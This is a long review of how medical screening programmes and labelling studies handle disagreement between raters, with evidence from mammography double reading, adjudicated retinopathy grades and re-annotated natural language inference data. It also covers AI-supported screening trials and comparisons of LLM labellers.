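The table below uses the Norwegian counts to compare the programme's procedure with two simpler rules. With only two readers there is no majority, so the counts can't show how a vote of three would have done. The nearest equivalent to outvoting the dissenter is to ignore an examination unless both readers flag it. In all three rows, the meeting still discusses the examinations that both readers flagged.

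| Rule for lone flags | Women recalled | Share of all women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 10,970 | 2.3% | 2,327 |
| Discuss them (the actual procedure) | 19,780 | 4.1% | 3,024 |
| Recall every one | 46,788 | 9.6% | 3,364, if tests would have found all 340 later cancers |

Discussing lone flags instead of ignoring them led to 8,810 more recalls and found 697 more cancers, or one for every 13 recalls. Recalling everyone with a lone flag would have added another 27,008 recalls and found, at best, one more cancer for every 79. By the rule for weighing a single flag, discussion is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless recall, while going further and recalling everyone requires a ratio of at least 78. These calculations don't account for the meetings needed to discuss about 36,000 lone flags.

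The figure of 79 could be too high or too low. Only 392,677 of the women, about 81%, were followed up to the next screening, so the count of 340 is probably too low. Scaling up the cancers found at that screening would lower the figure to about 68. But if only the 200 or so cancers above the normal rate could have been found earlier, the figure rises to about 135. If the British audit is a fair guide and only one later cancer in 13 had left a visible sign, it rises to around 1,000. The case for discussing lone flags is therefore much stronger than the case for recalling every woman who has one.

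The harm from a miss also depends on the cancer. Of the 340 later cancers, 243 turned up at the next screening, so dismissal delayed those women's diagnoses by about two years. The interval cancers are more worrying. Among all the women whose examinations the meetings had dismissed, the invasive interval cancers had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes. For invasive cancers that the programme caught through a lone flag, the figures were 11 mm and 16%. The comparison exaggerates the harm of waiting, because fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between screenings.

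Some of the cancers that only one reader flagged may never have caused harm. Of the cancers flagged by one reader, a quarter were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the milk ducts, compared with 16% of those flagged by both. The invasive ones also tended to be smaller and of lower grade. They may be dangerous cancers caught early, or slow ones that a woman could have lived with unknowingly. A positive biopsy confirms that the lone reader was right about the image, but doesn't show whether the woman benefited from the diagnosis.

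Martiniussen and colleagues suggest a middle course of offering women with a dismissed flag another mammogram after one year. This would mean more work and probably more false alarms. It would also require the programme to record that somebody had flagged the examination, instead of just filing it as negative.

### How much a flag is worth in other programmes

One Dutch region recalled everyone flagged by only one of the two readers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings there. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader, who didn't know the first reader's opinion, added 612 recalls, which led to 82 more cancer diagnoses.

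British units normally send disagreements to a third reader or a group, a step they call arbitration. Robinson and Johnston audited a unit in Northern Ireland that discussed 815 disagreements over two years, recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) covers two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire.

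| Programme | Lone flags | Recalls | Cancers | Recalls per cancer | Cancers per 100 lone flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Coventry and area | 5,635 | 1,519 | 128 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| Northern Ireland unit | 815 | 312 | 40 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Dutch region (second reader's flags only) | 612 | 612 | 82 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

A Dutch lone flag was about seven times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a Norwegian one, most likely because the readers were being asked different things. A Norwegian reader can give a 2 to a finding that is probably benign, knowing that a meeting will look at it again. A Dutch reader who flags an examination is sending the woman to hospital, and so presumably doesn't flag the faintest doubts. The Dutch programme recalled 3.6% of women, far below the 9.6% that the same rule would produce from the Norwegian scores. Part of that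 gap arises because fewer of the Dutch women were attending for the first time, when recalls are more common. Still, acting on every lone warning is practical if raters know that a warning has consequences, though milder suspicions then go unrecorded.

The British audits also found fewer cancers that only one reader had flagged. They made up 3.6% of all cancers in Garnett's audit and 8.5% (57 of 670) in a King's College Hospital audit, *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013). That may be partly because British readers are not always independent. In Scotland, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the second reader can see both the first reader's assessment and who made it. A second reader who sees a flag may well go along with it, and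 the case then counts as agreement. This would also explain why the second reader flagged 69% of the King's cancers on which the readers disagreed, although it is unclear from the audit whether its readers could see each other's opinions.

Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, also in the 2024 collection, found that double reading added 0.8 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in a Scottish centre's clinics for women with symptoms, a benefit they call minimal. The Norwegian lone flags added 1.4 per 1,000 in ordinary screening. The two figures are not very far apart, and a programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide that their time is better spent elsewhere.

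### Cancers that both readers miss

The lone flags also give a rough test of whether readers make their errors independently. Suppose the two Norwegian readers did so and were equally good. Each would have to catch about 87% of the visible cancers to produce 2,327 cancers flagged by both readers and 697 flagged by only one. Both would then miss only 1.7% of the visible cancers, or about 50.

In fact, 735 women whom both readers had passed developed an interval cancer. Most of these cancers were probably invisible at the time, but Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20 to 25% of interval cancers could be seen on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, 150 to 180 of the 735 cancers would have been visible, around three times as many as independent errors would produce. The estimate is crude because the reviewers had hindsight, but it suggests that some visible cancers are hard for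 every radiologist to detect. A third similar reader would catch fewer of them than the simple models predict.

### Using AI to decide who gets a second reader

Most second readings confirm that a normal mammogram is normal. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could reserve second readings for the examinations most likely to need them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, and *Screening performance and characteristics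 of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the workload and detection figures published earlier.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
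| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether removing most second readings would let more cancers through, and it set a limit of a 20% increase in interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which ruled out an increase that large. The apparent 12% fall could easily be due to chance.

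Screening found the 76 extra cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years, and some might never have surfaced. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help they got from the highlighted areas, so its results can't isolate the effect of how second readers were allocated.

Under this procedure, if the software gives a cancer a low score and the only radiologist misses it, no second radiologist can flag it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the trial's version of the software on Norwegian mammograms and found that 87.1% of screen-detected cancers had the top score. The other 12.9% would have had a single human reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, roughly halving the share that would have had only one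 human reader.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI to add an opinion instead of removing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read every examination without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score exceeded a set threshold, the examination went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

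## Adjudication studies: votes compared with discussion to agreement

Most labelling projects have no later diagnosis to check a vote against. In adjudication studies, several experts label each item alone, and the researchers record the majority vote. The same experts then discuss the items they disagreed on until they agree. In place of a diagnosis, the researchers treat the agreed answer as correct and count how often the vote differed from it.

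*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority votes with discussion to agreement for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease, with proliferative the most advanced. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs alone, then discussed those they had graded differently.

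After the discussions, 210 photographs had a grade of moderate or worse. Working alone, the three specialists had found 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote found 88.1%. The vote missed the other 25 (11.9%), which received that grade only after discussion. It wrongly graded only 10 of the remaining 1,603 photographs as moderate or worse.

The vote had graded 22 of the 25 missed cases as healthy. The specialists discussed only photographs they disagreed on, so in each of these 22 cases one specialist must have seen signs of disease when the other two saw none. Judged by the final grade, the lone dissenter was right. The same happened with 58 of the 125 mild cases. The published counts combine split votes with unanimous ones, so it is unclear how often a lone dissenter was wrong.

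### Why the votes and the discussions differed

Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, without discussing them. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' agreed grade on 193 photographs. A retina specialist reviewed each of these and recorded the likely reason for the difference.

| Likely reason | Photographs | Vote too low | Vote too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 (36%) | 63 | 6 |
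| Artifact or real lesion | 39 (20%) | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 (16%) | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 (13%) | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 (10%) | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 (5%) | 5 | 5 |

A missed microaneurysm is usually an oversight, and anyone who spots it can point it out to the others. The same artifacts, which are marks left by dust or the lens, recur on many photographs, so several raters can make the same mistake repeatedly. Telling a haemorrhage from a microaneurysm is more of a judgment call. The ophthalmologists' vote mistook each for the other about equally often, which suggests that the two groups had no common dividing line.

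These reasons are one specialist's opinion, formed after seeing both grades. The people who discussed the photographs were also more specialised than the people who voted, so the comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of expertise. The specialists' own vote differed from their agreed grade on only 113 photographs, and the agreed grade was higher on 97 of those.

### How the reference standard changes an AI model's score

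Krause and colleagues were developing an AI model to grade these photographs, and they scored several versions against both the specialists' vote and their agreed grades. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased photograph above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing one 0.5. The scores for detecting moderate or worse disease were:

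| Model | Scored against the vote | Scored against the agreed grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with larger images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The vote made the two earlier versions look better than the agreed grades did, so it understated the total improvement.

The choice mattered more for detecting mild or worse disease. When the researchers gave the model larger images, its score rose by only about 0.01 against the vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the agreed grades. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel in the small images but about seven in the large ones, so the larger images let the model detect lesions it had missed. But nearly half of the mild cases were labeled healthy under the vote, so a model that correctly detected disease in those photographs would have lost points. A team that relied on the vote could have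 concluded that larger images were hardly worth the extra computation.

Discussing every training image would have been far too expensive, so the team discussed only 3,737 photographs for tuning the model (0.22% of the number used for training) and left the ordinary labels on the rest. They credit this small set with substantial improvements, which is plausible. But they also changed the image size, the training data and the network design, so we can't tell from the results how much the discussed labels contributed.

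Many developers use simpler reference standards. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging products. Of these, 17% were labelled by one person, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more. The number was not specified for the remaining third.

### Where a vote is good enough

A vote can improve greatly on one person's label even if discussion would do better still. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of labelling this content against labels that policy experts had adjudicated. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items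 that get flagged. The table gives the difference in F1, in percentage points, between each method and a single review by a trained reviewer.

| Who labelled | Policy area A | Policy area B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone (high reasoning setting) | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three AI reviews | −1.8 | −0.6 |

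A vote among three human reviewers caught more violations than a single reviewer and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison was with a typical reviewer, so the vote may not beat the best reviewer.

The AI panel appears to consist of the three models in the table. Its vote did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat a single human review in both areas. As in the earlier example of one strong rater and two weaker ones, an equal vote can do worse than the best rater alone.

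Voting can also produce more repeatable labels than adjudication. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) graded photographs of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale by a single reader, by majority vote, and by two readers with a senior reader to settle their differences. They then repeated each procedure from the beginning. Majority vote was the most repeatable, although kappa was above 0.8 for all three methods. But 11% of the images were ungradable under the vote, compared with 1.5% under the other methods, so Domalpally and colleagues preferred adjudication. Losing a tenth of the images could easily do more harm to a clinical trial than slightly less repeatable grades.

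### Items that nobody discusses

In most of these studies, raters discuss only the items they disagree on. If all three of Krause's specialists missed the same lesion, the photograph entered the reference standard as healthy and the majority vote counted as correct.

This makes it hard to tell whether the specialists' errors were independent. If they were, a majority of the three would have found about 87% of the moderate or worse cases, close to the actual 88.1%. But the count leaves out any cases that all three missed, and the Norwegian screening records suggest that such shared misses can be common.

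A study in Thailand gives some idea of how much it matters when agreed grades go unchecked. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared an AI model with the national screening programme's graders on 25,326 photographs from the programme. Where the model and the local grader agreed, the researchers mostly accepted the shared grade. Where they disagreed and at least one grade was moderate disease or worse, two retina specialists took turns revising their grades. If the specialists still disagreed after three turns each, a senior specialist decided.

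Against this standard, the model found 96.8% of the moderate or worse cases and the local graders found 73.4%. The specialists then checked a random 5% of the photographs on which the model and the grader had agreed, and they accepted the shared grade for 96.2% of them. Only about 12% of all the photographs showed moderate or worse disease, so even a low error rate among the agreed photographs could hide many cases. When the researchers extrapolated from the sample, the share of cases found fell to 86.2% for the model and 61.1% for the graders.

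The model still performed much better, but its estimated miss rate rose from about 3% to 14%. Any project that relies on adjudicated labels should probably check a random sample of unanimous items, which takes much less work than discussing every item.

### When discussion changes the definition

Treating the agreed answer as the truth also assumes that the experts applied the same standard before and after they talked. Krause's specialists changed theirs during the discussions. The official definitions did not settle how to grade some photographs, such as whether one with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The specialists worked out more precise boundaries, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. Each of them said afterwards that grading this way was more precise than ordinary clinical practice.

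A specialist could therefore have applied the official definition reasonably and still been marked wrong under a boundary the group drew later. Krause and colleagues recognised this problem with a second condition, macular edema (swelling at the centre of the retina). They left the specialists' original edema grades out of the analysis because some specialists had looked for signs of edema in a wider area than the protocol specified. They kept the original retinopathy grades, although the boundaries between those grades had also shifted.

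This probably explains little of the 11.9%. In 22 of the 25 missed cases, the majority vote was for no disease, and moving the line between moderate and severe wouldn't change a grade from no disease to moderate. It more likely explains some of the 13 severe cases that were graded moderate by vote. A cleaner test would have the specialists agree on the boundaries first and then grade new photographs alone. If their vote still differed from the result of a later discussion, the definitions would be a much less likely cause.

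People may also give in to a colleague who is confident or senior. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues watched three sleep technologists settle their disagreements in person and noticed a bias towards the most dominant people and those who seemed most expert. They saw a similar problem when the same technologists met by video call. This is an observation of only one panel, but it led the researchers to make their main study anonymous and text-based. Krause's specialists met face to face, and a reader can't tell from their final grades whether a colleague pointed out a lesion or simply wore the others down.

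Regular meetings can raise agreement between graders without necessarily making them more accurate. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two doctors training in retinal disease graded the same eyes, and a senior specialist settled their differences every week. After eight meetings, their kappa for severity reached 0.91. They may have become more accurate or just learned the senior specialist's habits. Their measurements of how much of the retina had lost its blood supply still agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.49.

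### Do two panels reach the same answer?

Giving the same items to two separate panels is one way to test discussion without assuming that it finds the truth. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, did this with 1,100 chest X-rays. Two panels of three radiologists looked for six kinds of abnormality, first alone and then in anonymous online discussions. If a panel still disagreed after the last round, the researchers took a majority vote. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels under three rules.

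| Abnormality | Majority vote | Any single flag | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Air around the lung | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Discussion clearly improved agreement on fractures and fluid, but made little difference or slightly reduced agreement on other findings. Fractures are easy to overlook, but once one radiologist pointed one out, the others generally accepted it. Accepting every fracture that only one radiologist had flagged gave almost the same agreement between panels as discussing them, so a project could skip most of the discussion for fractures. The same rule worked badly for cloudy areas, where radiologists often saw the same patch but classified it differently.

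A lone dissenter sometimes persuaded the others with evidence. In one case, two of the three radiologists had called a heart normal until the third measured its width against the chest. In another, two panels read the same image, and each was split on whether there was air around the lung. After discussion, one panel agreed that there was and the other agreed that there was not. Either one panel had agreed on a wrong answer, or the image did not contain enough information to decide. A study with only one panel would have recorded whichever answer its panel reached as the truth.

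### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Most adjudication studies push experts to agree, which hides the cases where they would rather not agree. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) allowed raters to call a disagreement irresolvable. The study recruited 316 online workers for two tasks, deciding whether a product review was sarcastic and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Only the sentence task had written definitions.

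The researchers put the workers into groups of three, in which two had given the same answer and one had given the other. The workers discussed each item in two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". Some people dropped out, which left 206 full groups and 102 pairs with opposing answers.

Discussion made individual workers significantly more accurate on sentences with known answers. Two smaller groups, of 24 and 26 workers, reconsidered their labels without discussion, and the group of 26 also saw how others had answered. Neither group improved significantly, so the gain seems to come from exchanging reasons rather than from taking a second look or knowing that others disagree. However, the accuracy figures leave out "irresolvable" answers, which may have removed some of the hardest sentences.

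The length of a discussion also affects accuracy. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which workers reply to each other over several turns. On two difficult text tasks, the system improved accuracy far more than earlier systems with a single exchange of arguments, in which workers couldn't clear up misunderstandings.

In the sarcasm and sentence experiment, about half the groups of three agreed on the original majority's label. The other half includes both groups that stayed divided and groups that agreed with the dissenter. Schaekermann and colleagues take this result as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink, but because it combines those two outcomes, it doesn't show how often a correct minority won the others over.

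The reasons workers gave for a disagreement helped predict whether they would resolve it. Groups in which everyone called the item subjective had about one-ninth the odds of agreeing of groups in which no one did. The same comparison for vague definitions and for contradictory evidence in the text gave about one-quarter the odds for each. However, the workers chose these reasons after their discussions, and people who have just failed to agree may be quicker to call a question subjective.

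Groups that thought an item needed more expertise than they had were more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree and, when they did, less likely to be right. Perhaps the person who had noticed the decisive detail did most of the explaining in the successful groups. These estimates are imprecise, but a talkative member may help a group as well as dominate it.

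When raters disagree because a definition is vague, settling one item does little to prevent disagreement on the next. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), raters explain the criteria behind their answers and then write a guideline for similar cases, instead of a verdict on the item they discussed. Krause's specialists did much the same when they refined the grade boundaries.

Experts can also stay divided after a structured discussion. In the main part of Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues' study, 36 sleep technologists in panels of three classified 10,349 30-second segments of overnight recordings into five stages of sleep or waking. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 segments (44%). They then took turns reviewing the disputed segments, where they saw each other's reasons and had to cite a rule from the guidelines. This settled 2,876 disagreements, but 1,667 (37%) remained.

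The strongest predictor of a lasting disagreement was a dispute over whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. Citing the same guideline could not help two people who saw different things in the signal. Panels with a mix of more and less experienced members also left more disputes unresolved, as did panels whose members had used different filters to display the recording. Some of the 1,667 disputes may therefore have been avoidable, since some of the technologists were not looking at quite the same display. Each technologist also had only one turn, so the first to review a stretch of the recording could not respond to the other two.

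## Re-annotation studies: separating mistakes from defensible disagreement

In re-annotation studies, researchers collect new labels for already labeled items, either from many more raters or from the same raters later, and see which disagreements last. Unlike in adjudication studies, the raters are under no pressure to agree.

Much of this research uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Raters read a premise, which they must assume is true, and then a hypothesis. They choose "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false and "neutral" if the premise doesn't settle it. Some pairs of sentences divide careful readers, even though the task looks more like logic than like judging whether a joke is offensive. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "he" steps across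 a threshold and Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. This follows if Tommy is the one stepping through the door, but he may be waiting behind it to hit somebody else.

### More raters, same split

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 500 premise-hypothesis pairs from five datasets and showed each pair to 50 online raters. The raters used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings per pair.

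If people disagree only because of random noise around one right answer, their ratings should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. Two different readings of a pair should instead produce two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both patterns to most of the ratings and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. Clusters that appeared by chance would not improve the prediction.

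For most pairs, a single curve fit the ratings just as well, so raters shared one answer. But 20% of the pairs had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Adding raters measures the size of a split like that more precisely but can't remove it.

However, a lasting second cluster doesn't prove that both readings are valid, because a group of annotators can share the same mistaken belief, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

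The new majority label also differed from the published one for 21% of the pairs from SNLI and 29% of those from MNLI, two large inference datasets. Converting slider positions into three labels may account for part of the difference, but the result suggests that the original majority could often change with different raters.

To test whether raters disagree because isolated sentences lack context, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built new items from related words and showed them to raters as single words, in sentences, or with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain the wider spread, but tiredness alone shouldn't produce separate clusters of ratings. The evidence for such clusters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words, so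 the extra context apparently gave people more to interpret differently.

A larger project, ChaosNLI, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) report in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* that raters still disagreed strongly on a noticeable share of them. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) points out that the project had chosen pairs on which only three of the five original raters agreed. Its data therefore can't show how common such splits are in an ordinary dataset. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that new raters also disagreed about pairs on which all five original raters had agreed.

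Many of the splits may come from a gap in the instructions. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined 500 ChaosNLI pairs from each source dataset and found that nearly half left it unclear whether the two sentences were about the same thing. For example, "a man is asleep" contradicts "a man is running" only if it is the same man. A rater who assumes one man and a rater who assumes two both have a valid reason for their label, but one more line in the instructions would probably make them agree.

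### Asking raters to check their own labels

Vote counts can't separate mistakes from defensible readings, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues also collected reasons for the labels. Their four raters, master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each label.

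At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, with names removed. Each independently judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still upheld their reason.

In one premise, a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5.

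| Label | Who chose it | Reason | Who upheld it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Rater 4 | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Nobody |
| Neutral | Raters 1 and 3 | The premise gives a lowest price but no highest price | All four |
| Contradiction | Rater 2 | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Raters 3 and 4 |

Rater 4's label was a plain mistake, and everyone, including rater 4, later rejected it. Rater 2's label also counts as an error because rater 2 withdrew it, even though two colleagues thought the reason for it made sense. Rater 2 was probably right to withdraw it, since a lowest price of 5 cents doesn't rule out a highest price of $5. A majority vote would have produced "neutral" and removed both mistakes.

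The result was different for the sentence about Tommy. Three raters chose entailment, and one of them, rater 3, also chose neutral because the injured person might be someone else. The other two accepted neutral after reading that reason. A vote would have recorded only entailment and lost a reading that most of the raters came to find sensible.

The totals for all 500 pairs were as follows. "Distinct labels" counts a label once per pair of sentences, however many raters chose it.

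| | Labels with reasons | Distinct labels | Average per pair of sentences | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Upheld by the rater who gave them | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Upheld by at least two of the other three raters | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Raters upheld 88.6% of their own labels and reasons. The 221 they didn't uphold were spread over 188 pairs of sentences, so 37.6% of the pairs had at least one self-admitted error. Under the stricter definition, a label was an error only if no rater who had given it stood by it, which left 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) as errors.

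Mistakes and defensible disagreement were both common in this set, whose pairs were chosen to be contested. Counting each different label on a pair once, the raters gave 878 labels to 500 pairs, 378 more than if they had agreed on one label for each. Checking their own work removed about a third of that surplus, and going by their colleagues' verdicts would remove nearly two-thirds. After the raters' own checks, at least 125 pairs, a quarter of the total, still had two or more labels upheld by the raters who gave them. Under the colleagues' verdicts, at least 71 pairs would keep more than one label.

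The rise in alpha is less informative than it looks, because deleting the labels that most colleagues reject is almost bound to raise agreement, whether or not those colleagues are right. Raters also often upheld their own neutral labels, keeping 92 of the 118 that the others rejected. Some of these raters may have been right despite being in the minority, and others may just have been stubborn.

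### How suspicious is a label that few raters chose?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether low support predicts error. They ranked the 878 labels by the number of raters who had chosen them, from fewest to most, and examined the first 100. Of these, 42 were self-admitted errors, compared with the 14.7 expected in a random 100. The other 58 were upheld, so deleting all 100 would have removed more upheld labels than errors.

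The figure of 42 is approximate because the ranking has many ties. With four raters, a label can have only one to four supporters, so the 100 most suspect labels are presumably an arbitrary selection from a larger group with one supporter each.

Part of the pattern also follows from how the researchers define an error. A label with one supporter becomes an error as soon as that person withdraws it, while a label with three supporters becomes one only if all three do. The definition can't explain the whole pattern, because raters failed to uphold about 42% of the labels they had chosen alone, compared with 11.4% of their labels overall. Being outvoted is therefore evidence of a mistake, although raters in this dataset still upheld more than half of the labels they had chosen alone.

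Of the 58 surviving labels, at least 47 belonged to pairs that had another label its author also upheld. These look more like second readings of an ambiguous sentence than cases where a lone rater was right and everyone else was wrong. If a lone rater had convinced all the others, only that rater's label would have survived, which is true of at most 11 of the 100 labels. However, if a lone rater was right but the others refused to change their minds, the result would look the same as a defensible disagreement.

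Reading the reasons helped surprisingly little. When the researchers ranked labels by how many colleagues approved them, the 100 most suspect contained 47 errors, only five more than with simple counting. GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46. Ranking by ChaosNLI's 100 crowd labels per pair found only 35, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that a few trained raters detect errors better than a large crowd. That comparison favours the trained raters, because the errors were labels they themselves had rejected on a second look.

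Using a small language model to break the ties worked better. The researchers trained it on all the labels and recorded the probability it assigned to each during training. Among tied labels, they treated those with lower probabilities as more suspect. Average precision, which scores the whole ranking and not only the top 100, rose from 40.8% to 50.4%. The best ranking from colleagues' approvals scored 46.5%. A project that can't afford a second round of judgments could use this method to choose which lone labels to recheck.

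None of these tests shows which labels are correct. A rater who misread a sentence in August may misread it the same way in November and uphold the label. In the second round, raters also judged whether a reason made sense for a label, which is an easier standard to meet than whether the label was right. A rater who withdraws a label may give up a good answer because a colleague's reason sounded more convincing.

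### Testing whether a task has one truth or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to answer the question for a whole task instead of label by label. They borrow from survey research and psychology, where a recorded answer is usually treated as a true value plus several kinds of error. For labelling, they write

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

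where $Y^*_{ijt}$ is how inclined rater $i$ is to label item $j$ correctly on occasion $t$. The true label is $\mu_j$. The item's difficulty, $\beta_j$, affects everybody who labels it. A rater's stable tendencies, such as expertise or carelessness, are $\rho_i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise, such as tiredness or distraction.

If several answers can be valid, each rater has their own true label, $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is that rater's lasting interpretation of the item. If one rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, the difference is in $\delta_{ij}$. If a rater calls it offensive only at the end of a long shift, that is momentary noise.

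Chew and colleagues look at how raters judge one another's labels to find out which version suits a task. If there is one shared truth, these judgments should depend mostly on the item, because some items confuse everybody and the raters are otherwise interchangeable. If there are several truths, the judgments should depend more on who gave the label and who is judging it. For example, raters A and B might keep accepting each other's reasons and rejecting C's.

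They applied this to the second-round judgments from Weber-Genzel's four raters. The variances below show how much each source affected whether a rater accepted a label and its reason.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judging rater is in general | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The match between the labelling rater and the judging rater | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 |

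Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several truths, but their numbers don't support this very well. They say that if a task has several truths, the variance from who gave the label and from how the two raters match should be far larger than the variance from the item. Together, those two variances are 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance. The largest source of variance is strictness, and a strict rater may have a higher standard for what "makes sense" without reading the sentences differently.

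Even the 0.23 is hard to interpret. In four of the 16 pairings of labeller and judge, raters judged their own work, so a tendency to favour their own reasons would also raise the figure. The result is better described as mixed, and it is imprecise because there were only four raters. Chew and colleagues call their test evidence, not proof. They note that two raters may keep agreeing because they rely on the same bad shortcut, or because they are the only experts on the panel.

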